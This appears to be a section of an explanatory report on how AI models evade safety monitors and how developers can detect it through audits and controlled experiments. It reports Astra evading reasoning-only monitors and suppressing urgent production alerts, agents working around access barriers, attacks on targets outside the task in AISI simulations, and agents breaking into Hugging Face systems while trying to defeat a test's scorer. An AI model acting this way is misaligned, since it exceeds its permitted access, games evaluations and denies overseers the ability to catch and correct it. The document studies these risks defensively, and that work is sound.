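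When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out hidden sabotage in a copy of the company's systems, it was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only its reasoning. A monitor that also saw its actions, and was tuned to catch nearly everything, reduced successful evasion almost to zero. That fits the argument from costs, though such a monitor would raise many false alarms. Astra sometimes kept OpenAI's production monitor from raising its most urgent kind of alert. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal necessary reasoning inside ordinary text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks it can do without writing much down.

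### Whether models want to evade

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade. These tests measure ability, and the conflicting aim comes from the instruction. Without such an instruction, Astra mostly behaved better than its predecessor, Sol. In one test, the models received a warning or were denied access while working on a task, usually with little at stake. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

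A conflicting aim is less common in Astra but far from absent, and how often it appears can depend on how clearly developers state a limit. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the Institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its behavior.

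In a July 2026 incident, AI agents' behavior seemed to depend on both their aim and their belief about oversight. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 agents took part, and they seemed mainly interested in how the test's scorer worked, not in stealing the answers. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They had concluded from a paper about the test that the scorer would check how they reached their answers, and they put much effort into defeating that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check.

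The scorer was grading a test, not filtering for safety. Developers also train models on scored tasks, so the agents may have already been interested in scorers because of that training. But the incident shows that agents will sometimes act on their beliefs about an evaluator, and that those beliefs can come from reading and can be wrong.

A model's false belief about the monitor also complicates the definition of evasion used so far, which is that the model's bad outputs would have shifted if the monitor had different gaps. A model that is trying to get past an imaginary monitor won't respond to a change in the real one. To detect this, an experimenter has to vary what the model is told about the monitor while keeping the monitor the same.

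### Auditing what passed

A developer can look for evasion by taking a random sample of accepted outputs and checking them by some means other than the monitor. This has an advantage over a test, because the developer picks the sample after the model has written it, and the model can't behave differently for the outputs that the auditor will see. (It may still behave well throughout if it expects audits.)

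In the example from the start of this section, a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 60% increases the share of bad outputs among those that pass from 1.1% to 6.3%. In an audit of 200 outputs that passed, the expected number of bad ones rises from about 2 to about 13. A developer who investigates whenever an audit finds seven or more would raise a false alarm less than 1% of the time and notice the change about 97% of the time. Smaller changes are harder to detect. If the miss rate only doubled, to 20%, the developer would notice in about one audit in six.

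The monitor's flag rate would mislead a developer, because it falls from 9.9% of outputs to 4.9%. The table compares this with other changes that a developer might confuse with it.

| What happened | Bad outputs | Miss rate | Outputs flagged | Bad outputs expected in an audit of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% | 9.9% | 2.2 |
| The monitor misses more | 10% | 60% | 4.9% | 12.6 |
| The model behaves better | 4.4% | 10% | 4.9% | 0.9 |
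| The model behaves worse | 40% | 10% | 36.6% | 12.6 |

A monitor that misses more will lower the flag rate and worsen the audit results. But a better model would also lower the flag rate, and a worse model would also worsen the audit results, so neither change is enough alone to show that the monitor is missing more. Both changes together do show it, provided that the false-alarm rate hasn't changed.

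When bad outputs are rare, an audit has to check many outputs to find any. At the rates used earlier for Claude Code's classifier, about one accepted command in 5,900 is bad, so a developer would have to check nearly 12,000 to expect to find two bad ones. The auditor also has to be good at finding errors, and the language models that rechecked maths solutions for Rao and colleagues found far fewer than human experts did. An auditor with the same blind spots as the monitor would miss the same bad outputs. A small audit also deters little. If it covers 200 outputs in a million, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's applicant would keep lying unless the penalty for getting caught were about 2,000 times the benefit of acceptance.

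Even a clear rise in the miss rate doesn't prove intent, because a monitor can miss more when the model is taking no account of it. Users may have brought harder tasks, on which bad outputs happen to resemble good ones. A new model may make subtler mistakes, as GPT-4o seemed to do on Iyengar's programming tasks. Fine-tuning may have shifted the activations that a probe reads.

Running the old and new models on the same tasks would show whether the tasks or the new model is responsible. If it is the model, the developer can run it on those tasks with and without a description of the monitor in its instructions. A higher miss rate with the description would suggest that the model is responding to it. The developer should count all bad outputs in both runs, whether flagged or accepted, because a model that knows about a monitor may also misbehave less.

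A more telling comparison gives the model descriptions of two monitors that are equally accurate but have different gaps. If the model's bad outputs shift towards whichever gaps the description mentions, harder tasks and subtler mistakes can't explain the shift. For agents that receive refusals, the developer can compare second attempts after a bare refusal with those after a refusal that includes an explanation. If bad commands pass more often after an explanation, the agents are using it to get past the monitor, whether or not they intend to.

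A model that recognises these experiments as tests may ignore the description. A positive result would still be strong evidence of evasion, but a negative result would be much weaker evidence against it.
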